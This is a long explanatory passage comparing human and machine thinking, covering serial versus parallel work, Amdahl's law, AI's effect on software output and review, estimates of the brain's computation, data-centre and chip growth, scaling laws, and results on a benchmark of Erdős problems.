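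Zheng and Meister estimate that the colour-sensing cells of one eye can transmit far more, 1.6 billion bits a second, and they can't explain why so little of this affects what a person does. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that neural engineering may be unable to get around the limit on conscious thought. If he is right, a brain implant won't let people keep up with faster machines.

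The main criticism is that the figure omits what people do without thinking about it. Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, called the result for conscious tasks "airtight", but said that counting processes such as walking could raise the rate considerably, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, which makes brain implants, estimated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and are recorded ten times a second.

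That number is probably too high, because it treats each position as if it couldn't be predicted from the one before. A knee that is bending now will usually be a little more bent a tenth of a second later, just as a "u" usually follows a "q". Zheng and Meister also leave out movements that make no difference to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. Still, regaining balance on a slippery step is a task with a right answer, and the brain handles it while the person is talking about something else.

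Even a correct bit rate for behaviour would be a poor measure of the brain's internal work. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a pawn has produced only a few bits, a rate of almost zero. A model's output rate is a poor measure of its internal computation for the same reason.

### Times for whole tasks

A token is a piece of text, sometimes just a comma. Some thoughts that take a person a moment require several paragraphs of written reasoning from a model, but even a single token can depend on a great deal of calculation. Timing a person and a model on the same task until they reach equally good results is therefore a better test of thinking speed than counting tokens per second.

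The time a model takes to finish a task depends as much on how many tokens it writes as on how fast it writes them. Suppose a developer needs an hour to fix a fault in a program, and a model writes 200,000 tokens of reasoning and code to reach the same fix. This takes the model 62 minutes at 54 tokens a second, or about four and a half minutes at 750. If it needs only 20,000 tokens, it takes about six minutes at the slower speed and 27 seconds at the faster one. The model could therefore be anywhere from no faster than the developer to more than 130 times faster, not counting time spent waiting for other software.

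In a test by GitLab, whose platform developers use to store and check code, GPT-6 Astra finished a typical programming run 43.4% faster than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 42.7% fewer tokens. The percentages are so close that nearly all the time saved probably came from writing less. Astra also solved fewer of the tasks, 63.3% against 76.7%, so it may have sacrificed some quality for speed. GitLab did not time people on the same tasks, so we can't tell from this test how either model's speed compares with a developer's.

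There are few good comparisons with people, and older ones show that the speed gap varies enormously between tasks. In the discussion under the clock-speed post, someone claimed that whenever a computer can do a task, it does it far faster than a person. The reply was that a model writing 50 tokens a second is only about 20 times faster than a quick typist, while computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Chess in 1997 was a counterexample to the claim. IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers could match the best humans only with far more time to think than the humans had.

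Much office work is still at an earlier stage than chess was then. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of an employee, so the models were not yet good enough at those tasks for a comparison of speed to make sense.

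## What does faster thinking gain, and what still has to wait?

When each step of a problem depends on the last, a mind that thinks a hundred times faster than a person can solve it long before a hundred people could. Most projects also involve waiting for something outside the mind, such as a chemical reaction, a delivery or somebody else's approval, and faster thinking helps much less with that part of the work.

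### Problems that can't be shared out

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates serial work with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, the printed numbers immediately settle many of the blanks, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard one, most blanks depend on other blanks, so helpers have little to do until someone fills in the next one. One hard puzzle may take as much total work as many easy ones, but only the easy ones go faster with more people. The example is loose, since helpers could also try different guesses on the hard puzzle.

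Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, distinguishes problems that many helpers can finish much faster from problems where they seemingly can't. One person adding a million numbers needs about a million steps, but enough helpers can finish in 20 rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The circuit value problem, which is to work out the output of a network of simple logic gates from its inputs, seems to have no such shortcut. A gate's output can depend on the outputs of earlier gates, so the obvious method is to work through them in order. If the longest chain has a million gates, this method takes a million rounds, however many helpers there are.

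The reason to doubt that a shortcut exists is indirect. If a computer can solve a problem in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, it can also quickly rewrite that problem as a circuit value problem. A fast parallel method for circuit value problems would therefore work for all these problems, including many for which nobody has found one. The circuit value problem and others with this property are called P-complete. Most computer scientists think P-complete problems are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

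More helpers can still save time, but it takes an absurd number of them. Suppose the result halfway along a chain is a string of 100 binary digits. While one helper works through the first half, others could work through the second half for every possible string, and the job would take half as long. But that would require about a million trillion trillion helpers, one for each string.

Liu and colleagues argue that many of the tasks people want AI to do are inherently serial, including mathematical reasoning, planning and simulating physical systems. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and making those layers wider doesn't add sequential steps. Having the model write out its reasoning does add steps, because each new token can build on the ones before. They also prove that adding rounds doesn't let diffusion models, which typically produce an image by removing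 noise over many rounds, overcome the limit of a fixed-depth network.

They ran no experiments of their own but cite several that fit the hypothesis. Models that wrote one long chain of reasoning did better on four mathematics benchmarks than models that split the same total number of tokens among several shorter chains and took a majority vote. An eight-layer network controlled a simulated humanoid robot better than a four-layer network whose layers were 16 times as wide.

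This is decent evidence that depth is useful, but it doesn't show that depth is irreplaceable, because voting is a poor way to combine parallel work. No answer can build on another. The theory also covers only the general form of a problem, so a parallel method may still solve most practical cases or get close enough to the right answer.

### Depth against numbers

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, applies the same distinction to the history of technology. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, because some discoveries need others to come first. He calls the capacity to take many steps in sequence "serial causal depth", and computers have a great deal of it. If people had held a single conversation for 150,000 years, with a remark every five seconds, they would have made about a trillion remarks. A processor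 from 2013 could complete a hundred times as many sequential steps in one day.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to value depth of thought above the number of thinkers. Intel has not doubled its research staff to produce new chips twice as fast, which suggests that its later discoveries depend on earlier ones it has yet to make. He also judges that science changed the world no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the later period had far more scientists. And in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won an internet game against a "World Team" in which about 5,000 people voted on a typical move.

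The chess match is weaker evidence than it looks. The team played much better than its best members could have played alone, so numbers did help. Most of the voters were far below Kasparov's level, and he was reading their discussions during the game. In a team of AI copies, every member could be as skilled as the strongest, and they might share their analysis without putting everything into words.

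The argument from science has a similar problem. Yudkowsky's preferred explanation for why extra scientists add little is that human institutions use them badly. If he is right, the history of science is weak evidence about how well a large group of AI copies would work together. It would support serial depth over more copies only if the discoveries had to come in a long sequence.

The main objection to valuing speed is that a fast thinker still needs slow instruments. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would gain little, because they would still have to wait for telescope time. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, since a mathematician needs little except time to think. He argues that most research is closer to mathematics than to astronomy, because most laboratories shut at night so that the researchers can sleep, and somebody would keep the equipment running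 if it were the bottleneck.

But this only shows that there is some slack when researchers think at human speed. Equipment used eight hours a day can do at most three times as much work by running 24 hours a day, so researchers who thought a hundred times faster would soon be waiting for it. They would then have a strong reason to build faster equipment, as Yudkowsky points out, though building it would take time too. He ended up doubting that faster hardware would be a key continuing cause of an intelligence explosion, and expected more from better algorithms.

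### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which limited what ten cooks could do for one dinner, also limits what faster thinking can do for a project:

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting that faster thinking cannot shorten. If the thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, so the project is about 3.6 times faster. If the thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project takes 20.8 days and is about 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 20 days of waiting, so the project can never be more than five times faster.

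The law assumes that the project stays the same. Someone who thinks ten times faster might instead spend the whole 100 days on a more ambitious project, with 20 days of waiting and 80 days of fast thinking. That project would have taken 820 days at the old speed, so the gain is a factor of 8.2. Under this calculation, known as Gustafson's law, the gain keeps rising with speed, but only if the extra thinking doesn't require extra waiting.

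Better thinking can also remove some of the waiting. If it removes a fraction c, the maximum overall speedup becomes 1/((1 − p)(1 − c)). In the example, removing half the waiting raises the maximum from fivefold to tenfold, and removing 90% raises it to fiftyfold.

A fast thinker can spend more thought on this than a person would. Suppose the 20 days of waiting consist of ten experiments that take two days each. At a thousand times human speed, the original 80 days of thinking take about two hours. The thinker could do ten times as much thinking, in 0.8 days, to work out which four experiments are needed. The project would then take 8.8 days instead of 100, making it over eleven times faster. Thinking speed alone could not achieve this, because running all ten experiments would still take 20 days.

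Simulation can replace some experiments. Finding the shape of a protein used to take months or years of laboratory work, but since 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 program has predicted many shapes with similar accuracy in minutes or hours. It could do this only because its developers trained it on around 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over five decades. A drug company can't learn from a predicted shape whether a medicine is safe, so it still has to run trials and wait for the results.

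### Where software development slows down

Software is a good place to look for these limits, because AI has sped up writing code far more than the work around it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking, and merging it adds the changes to the main version of the program.

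The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use did not change in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which average over the whole period after adoption, gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

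Checking did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times its earlier level across the company while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly by having AI do the checking too. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%.

In terms of Amdahl's law, the company shortened the slow step, human review, by skipping some of it. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of their changes afterwards, which suggests that much of the review had been unnecessary. But the study couldn't measure defects that take longer to appear. The company also adopted AI enthusiastically and did not limit developers' spending on it, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

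In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work further along the path from writing code to delivering it to customers, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They compared the two groups 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

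The full set of AI tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (published versions of a program) by only 30%. The gains from AI agents that work alongside a developer shrank even more sharply, from 741% for lines of code to 65% for pull requests and 20% for releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew somewhat, but total use of new apps didn't increase.

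Some of this shrinkage may come from the measurements. AI tools tend to write wordier code, which exaggerates the gain in lines. The release figure covers only developers who had published something in the weeks before adoption, and the data come from public projects. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period. When Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, they found a 23% rise in commits, some of which may be due to that timing. This rise is too small to explain the 180%, but it is nearly as large as the effect on releases.

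Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The key number is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for a shortage of human work. It is zero if more code is useless without more review. Suppose that, with human effort fixed, a 1% increase in code initially raises finished output by 0.8%. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited code could multiply output by at most 1/(1 − 0.8), or five, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which lowers the limit to about 1.7.

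Neither study measured how fast a machine thinks, and the bottleneck in both was largely human work. An AI that could review code and plan releases as well as a person would remove much of that bottleneck, though it could not make a chemical reaction finish sooner. The studies are good evidence that speeding up one stage of a job helps less than people expect, but they don't show a lasting limit on what AI can do for software.

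### One fast thinker or many slow ones

An operator can use the same chip to run one copy of a model quickly or many copies more slowly. Suppose each batch of tokens, one per copy, takes 2 milliseconds for reading the model's weights, plus 0.02 milliseconds per copy for the arithmetic and for reading what that copy has written so far. These figures are invented, but they show how the trade works:

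| Copies running at once | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 495 | 495 |
| 100 | 250 | 25,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 |

The chip costs the same per hour in each case, apart from some difference in electricity, so a token from the single fast copy costs about 80 times as much as a token from one of the 400 slow ones. Dividing the weights among several chips would make the single copy even faster but would further raise the cost per token.

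Whether the speed is worth the money depends on how much of the job can be done in parallel. If a job needs 40 million tokens and can be split perfectly, the 400 slow copies finish it in about 17 minutes, while the fast copy takes more than 22 hours. If the job is a single chain of a million tokens, the fast copy finishes in 34 minutes, while a slow copy takes nearly three hours, and using the other 399 doesn't shorten that time.

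Extra speed also helps little once most of the remaining time is waiting. In the 100-day project, going from 100 to 1,000 times human speed would save only about 17 hours. Unless those hours were very valuable, the owner would do better to spend the money on more copies of the AI and start a second project.

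## How does the computation available to a machine compare with a human brain?

The best-known estimate is that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a million billion arithmetic operations a second) is probably fast enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software. One Nvidia H100, until recently the most common AI chip, can do about twice as many in low-precision arithmetic. The largest AI data centre has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and a thinking machine needs more than arithmetic.

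### Counting the brain's operations

The usual method starts from synapses. When a spike arrives at a synapse, it changes the next neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can imitate this by looking up a number for the strength and adding it to a running total, so the calculation is:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

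If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving one spike every ten seconds, and each spike takes one FLOP, matching the brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s. With 10¹⁵ synapses, one spike a second and 100 FLOP per spike, it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020) found this range plausible in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

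The estimates are of how much computation would be enough to match human performance at tasks, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week as well as an average reviewer would. The minimum needed could be far lower. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies two numbers with a tiny fraction of the operations that a brain uses.

A second method estimates the computation needed to do the job of a part of the nervous system that people understand fairly well, then scales up. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1998 with the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement. He estimated that a program would need about a billion instructions a second to do this. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain. This assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina, so Carlsmith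 gives the method less weight. He also notes that estimates based on some artificial networks trained to imitate retinal neurons are higher.

The brain's energy supply puts a rough upper limit on its computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than that many operations a second. Carlsmith thinks a computer is unlikely to need more than this to match the brain, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. A computation can in principle avoid erasing anything, and a computer might need many steps to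 imitate what a chemical reaction does in one.

The last method measures communication. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a test that scores supercomputers by how many connections they follow per second when searching a huge random network ("traversed edges per second", or TEPS). A brain can't take the test, but a spike crossing a synapse is roughly like following a connection. With 180 to 320 trillion synapses, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain would score between 18 and 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer in 2014 scored 23 trillion.

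This estimate is independent of Moravec's, but it multiplies the same two quantities as the synapse method, so agreement with that method is not extra evidence. AI Impacts nevertheless presents it as fairly independent of estimates based on computation. The estimate is useful because it compares the brain with a machine's ability to move data, which often limits performance more than arithmetic does. The comparison is rough because each neuron has thousands of connections, while each point in the test network has about 32.

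### Why some estimates are far higher

Estimates based on counting synapses represent each synapse with only one or two numbers. Neurons also exchange current directly through electrical junctions, affect their neighbours with electric fields and release gases that pass through cell membranes. Other brain cells, called glia, may also take part in the brain's computation. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to copy a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, and the networks needed five to eight layers to do it well. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that simulating the whole brain would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s if the simulation tracked only the neurons' spiking, and about 10²² if it tracked the electrical currents inside each cell.

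The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Simulating 302 neurons takes very little computing power, so the obstacle is that researchers don't know enough about how the neurons work. For the same reason, nobody can be sure which details a model of the human brain could safely leave out.

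Carlsmith found that experts disagreed partly about where the burden of proof lies. Some started with a simple model that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail matters, while others started with the full biology and asked for evidence that each simplification was safe. Few experiments can settle the matter, so people tend to stay near their starting positions. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower estimates.

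The highest figures are mostly estimates of how much computation it takes to copy the brain's machinery. Reproducing its thinking probably takes far less, just as an engineer can predict a wing's lift without following every air molecule around it, which would take more computation than any machine has. So 10²² is a poor guide to what a thinking machine needs, though this doesn't establish that 10¹⁵ is enough.

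### What holds the brain near its size

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or 2% of the body's weight, and uses around a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Doubling its size would require another 20 watts, or about 410 kilocalories a day. Someone with a supermarket nearby can easily get that much extra food, but it would have been hard to find for most of human history.

Birth also limits brain size. A newborn's head is about 9.5 centimetres across, and the narrowest part of the birth canal is only about a centimetre wider. Humans partly get around this by being born with brains less than 30% of adult size, which means a long childhood. The brain takes about six years to reach 90% of its full size, and its wiring keeps maturing into a person's mid-twenties.

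A larger brain would also have longer fibres. If it grew to eight times its volume and kept its shape, every fibre would be twice as long. A signal that takes 150 milliseconds to travel along one of the longest, slowest fibres would then take 300. Thicker fibres could make up for this, but a myelinated fibre needs roughly twice the diameter to carry signals twice as fast, so it would take up four times the cross-section and leave less room for everything else.

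Heat seems to be the least important limit on brain size. About 750 millilitres of blood flow through the brain each minute, and the brain's 20 watts of heat warm that blood by only about 0.4 °C. A brain with twice the tissue and twice the blood supply would run no hotter. So heat limits how much power each gram of tissue can use more than it limits the total amount of tissue.

Animals with different bodies can support larger brains despite these drawbacks. An elephant's brain weighs about 5 kilograms and a sperm whale's about 8. But the argument from expandable computation needs only the weaker claim that nobody can add much to a working brain, which is plainly true.

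### How much computation machines have

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies now disclose little about their training runs, so some later runs may have been larger.

The machines themselves have grown more slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers rose about 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs rose twofold and their cost 1.9-fold. If these trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion. Growth at single sites has since been faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the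 record for electrical capacity has doubled every ten months. Much of the difference comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

The largest AI data center in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 1,246 megawatts of computing hardware, equivalent to 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips. Earlier that month, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had listed it at 946 megawatts, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic. The estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about 80% of the power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

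Epoch AI measures chips in H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Chips rarely reach their peak speed in real work. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock of AI chips passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, after tripling in 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, which would take the total to nearly 40 million by the end of 2026.

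### A data centre against a brain

Colossus 2 can draw 1,246 megawatts, as much power as 62 million human brains at 20 watts each. This is a fair measure of how much energy people are willing to use for machine computation, and a brain inside a skull could never use nearly as much. But power use doesn't measure thinking, since an aluminium smelter, which doesn't think, can use as much power as a small city.

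Comparing arithmetic operations is better than comparing power. At about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 has a peak of about 3 × 10²¹. If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that equals 3 million brains, far fewer than the 62 million estimated from the machine's power supply. On this estimate, the brain gets about 20 times as much computation from each joule. If the brain does only 10¹³ FLOP/s, the machine is already more efficient.

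Training a model can also be compared with raising a person. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs roughly 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP in thirty years, or about 950 million seconds. Training Grok 4 took about 530 times as much computation.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Brains that Colossus 2 could match at peak | Thirty-year lifetimes in Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 300 million | 53,000 |
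| 10¹⁵ | 3 million | 530 |
| 10¹⁷ | 30,000 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 3 | about 1/1,900 |

Grok 4 did not have the abilities of 530 educated people, or even all the abilities of one. This may be because its training method used computation much less efficiently than a child's brain does, or because the true figure for the brain is nearer the bottom of the table. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which gave the child a brain already well prepared for learning. So a large training run doesn't prove that a model has learned as much as a person, though it makes insufficient computation a less likely explanation for whatever the model lacks.

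Computer hardware passed the estimates of the brain's computing power some time ago, but this did not produce a mind. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a chip costing about $10,000 could already perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷.

Equating one chip with one brain counts only arithmetic, and machines compare much less well on memory. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes. If a machine needs one byte to store the strength of each synapse, one brain takes 180 to 320 trillion bytes, which would fill 2,250 to 4,000 H100s. If Colossus 2 has about as much memory per H100-equivalent as an H100 does, it could hold only about 370 to 650 different brains, not 3 million. Copies of the same brain could share most of that memory, as users of a language model share its weights. Nobody knows whether a thinking machine needs a byte per synapse.

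### One brain or eight billion

A good objection to all these comparisons is that humanity can expand what it does without bigger brains, by adding people, writing things down and building tools. Human brains have been about their present size for perhaps 300,000 years, and nearly everything people have learned to do in that time came from these other kinds of growth. A machine built to do a scientist's job should therefore be compared with a scientist who has colleagues, a library and computers.

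The world's AI chips appear to use less power and provide less computation than all human brains combined. The brains of 8.2 billion people use about 164 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The January 2026 stock of 15 million H100-equivalents matches the computation of about 30 million brains (less than 0.4% of humanity) if a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 3 billion brains (more than a third) if it performs 10¹³ FLOP/s.

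The objection shows that a machine can have more computation than one person without surpassing civilisation as a whole. It is weaker against the claim that machines can expand in a way that people can't, because the human population grows by less than 1% a year, far more slowly than the stock of AI chips. An AI system can also use the same libraries and tools that people use, so these don't give people a lasting advantage over it.

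### How far machines can grow

The computation available to machines is limited even now, though people sometimes call it "unlimited". Money is one limit. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI, twice its earlier share. Another six doublings would take it to about 90%. In June, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of five of the largest technology companies to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow or use savings. However, Epoch AI's study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

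Buyers with enough money still need chips, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that a single company in Taiwan makes nearly all of them. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. The supply of this memory is the main constraint on Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of it as its usable domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

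Then the chips need a building with electricity, which means permits, power lines and often gas turbines. The sites that Epoch AI tracked take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The largest site on its November list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. The record would pass 4,000 megawatts by then if it kept doubling every ten months. Companies may still start a bigger project, but those already under way fall short of the trend.

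According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year from January 2026, it would match the computing capacity of all human brains, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, in about six years. With no improvement in efficiency, the chips would then need about 8,200 gigawatts, more than twice the world's present electricity output. If efficiency kept improving about 1.4-fold a year, as the growth of single sites suggests, they would need around 900 gigawatts, or roughly a quarter of present output, which would still be an enormous amount to build for in six years.

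In the longer run, physics limits how efficient chips can become. Colossus 2 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation at its peak speed. Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, about 150 million times less. But an operation erases more than one bit. A multiplying circuit of 20,000 transistors has about 5,000 logic gates, and if each gate erases a bit, chips could become about 30,000 times more efficient before reaching the bound. Engineers may never get close to it, because switches that work so near the bound make frequent errors. Circuits that avoid erasing bits could in principle go beyond it, but nobody has built a practical computer that way.

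More efficient chips can't support exponential growth forever, because the heat they produce must be removed. If the power used by all AI chips doubled every ten months, in about 18 years it would exceed the power of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. The speed of light also limits the size of a machine whose parts must work closely together, as the earlier calculation of signal delays showed. A bigger machine can still do more in total, but it has to work more like a group of separate minds.

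No known limit on machine computation is anywhere near the capacity of a human brain, though "unlimited" is too strong a word. Even if matching a brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought unlikely, one site in Memphis can already do enough arithmetic per second to match about three brains.

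## What does more computation buy?

Someone with spare computation can train a larger model, let a model think for longer, or run more copies of it. Each of these usually improves results, but each further gain takes more computation than the last. How much that matters depends on how valuable a small improvement is.

### Training a larger model

During training, a model repeatedly guesses the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The model's error, called its loss, is the average of −ln(p) over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 6 to 0.25%.

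A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as the resources for training grow. OpenAI published the best-known ones in 2020, and the one for training compute is roughly:

L = k × C^(−0.05)

Ten times the training compute reduces a model's loss by 11%. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability the model gives the correct token would rise from 5% to 6.9%. Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

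In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that these are terrible returns. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. According to the formula, each step cut the loss by only 19%. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely call a problem tractable if the computation it needs grows as the 20th power of the quality they want. He told 80,000 Hours that halving the error twice more would probably be infeasible.

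His arithmetic is right, but loss is an awkward measure of quality. Halving it from 6 to 3 makes the correct token 20 times as probable. Some loss is also unavoidable, because no model can predict details such as a stranger's phone number. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study therefore fitted a curve with a floor of about 1.7. On that curve, ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 30%, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute. Ord considers this curve worse news than the 2020 formula, because total loss falls more slowly than a power law would predict.

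### Why a small gain can bring a new ability

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large gain in one skill may hardly change it. Suppose one token in 200 is the answer to a sum, and could be any number from 0 to 99. A model that can't add gives each number a probability of 1%, for a loss of 4.6 on that token. If the model learns to add, that loss drops to nearly zero, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.023, which is less than 1% of an average loss of 3.

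Small gains also build up over long tasks. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Ord suggests in another essay, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. At 3% a minute, an agent finishes a 100-minute task 5% of the time. At 2% a minute, it finishes 13% of the time, and the length of task it can complete half the time rises from 23 minutes to 34. But there is no fixed relationship between these failure rates and the loss in a scaling law, so the formula can't predict which abilities will appear or when.

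Ord accepts that more compute can be a good investment even when it reduces loss only slightly. A system that could do half of all human work would justify an enormous training bill, and the companies that bet on scaling saw that they could afford to multiply compute thousands of times. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, adds that the compute in a scaling law is an abstract amount of calculation. Its practical cost depends on the efficiency of the hardware and software, so a company can keep scaling despite small reductions in loss if calculation gets cheaper fast enough.

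### Thinking for longer

A model that reasons for longer can check its work and try another approach. OpenAI's 2024 chart for its o1 model shows accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rising steadily with thinking time, but each step along the chart's horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so each equal gain in accuracy takes more compute than the last.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good answers. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning productively. If so, much of the recent progress depends on extra thinking that somebody has to pay for every time the model does a task, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

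On some tasks, the gains from extra time shrink quite early. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 12 hours on problems that a program could score. On one problem, classifying the points in a network, the average score was 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel on a programming-contest problem improved their best score by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget.

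Other tasks benefit more from longer work. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as an organisation of up to nine copies. When a single copy was allowed as many tokens as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain but took about three times as long. Much of the benefit of the extra copies was therefore speed.

### Two of 68 open problems

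The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main catalogue of them, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, and Epoch AI made them into a test. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and that four other models solved none. At $300 for each of 68 problems, the run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The three extra solutions therefore cost roughly $67,000 each.

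| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

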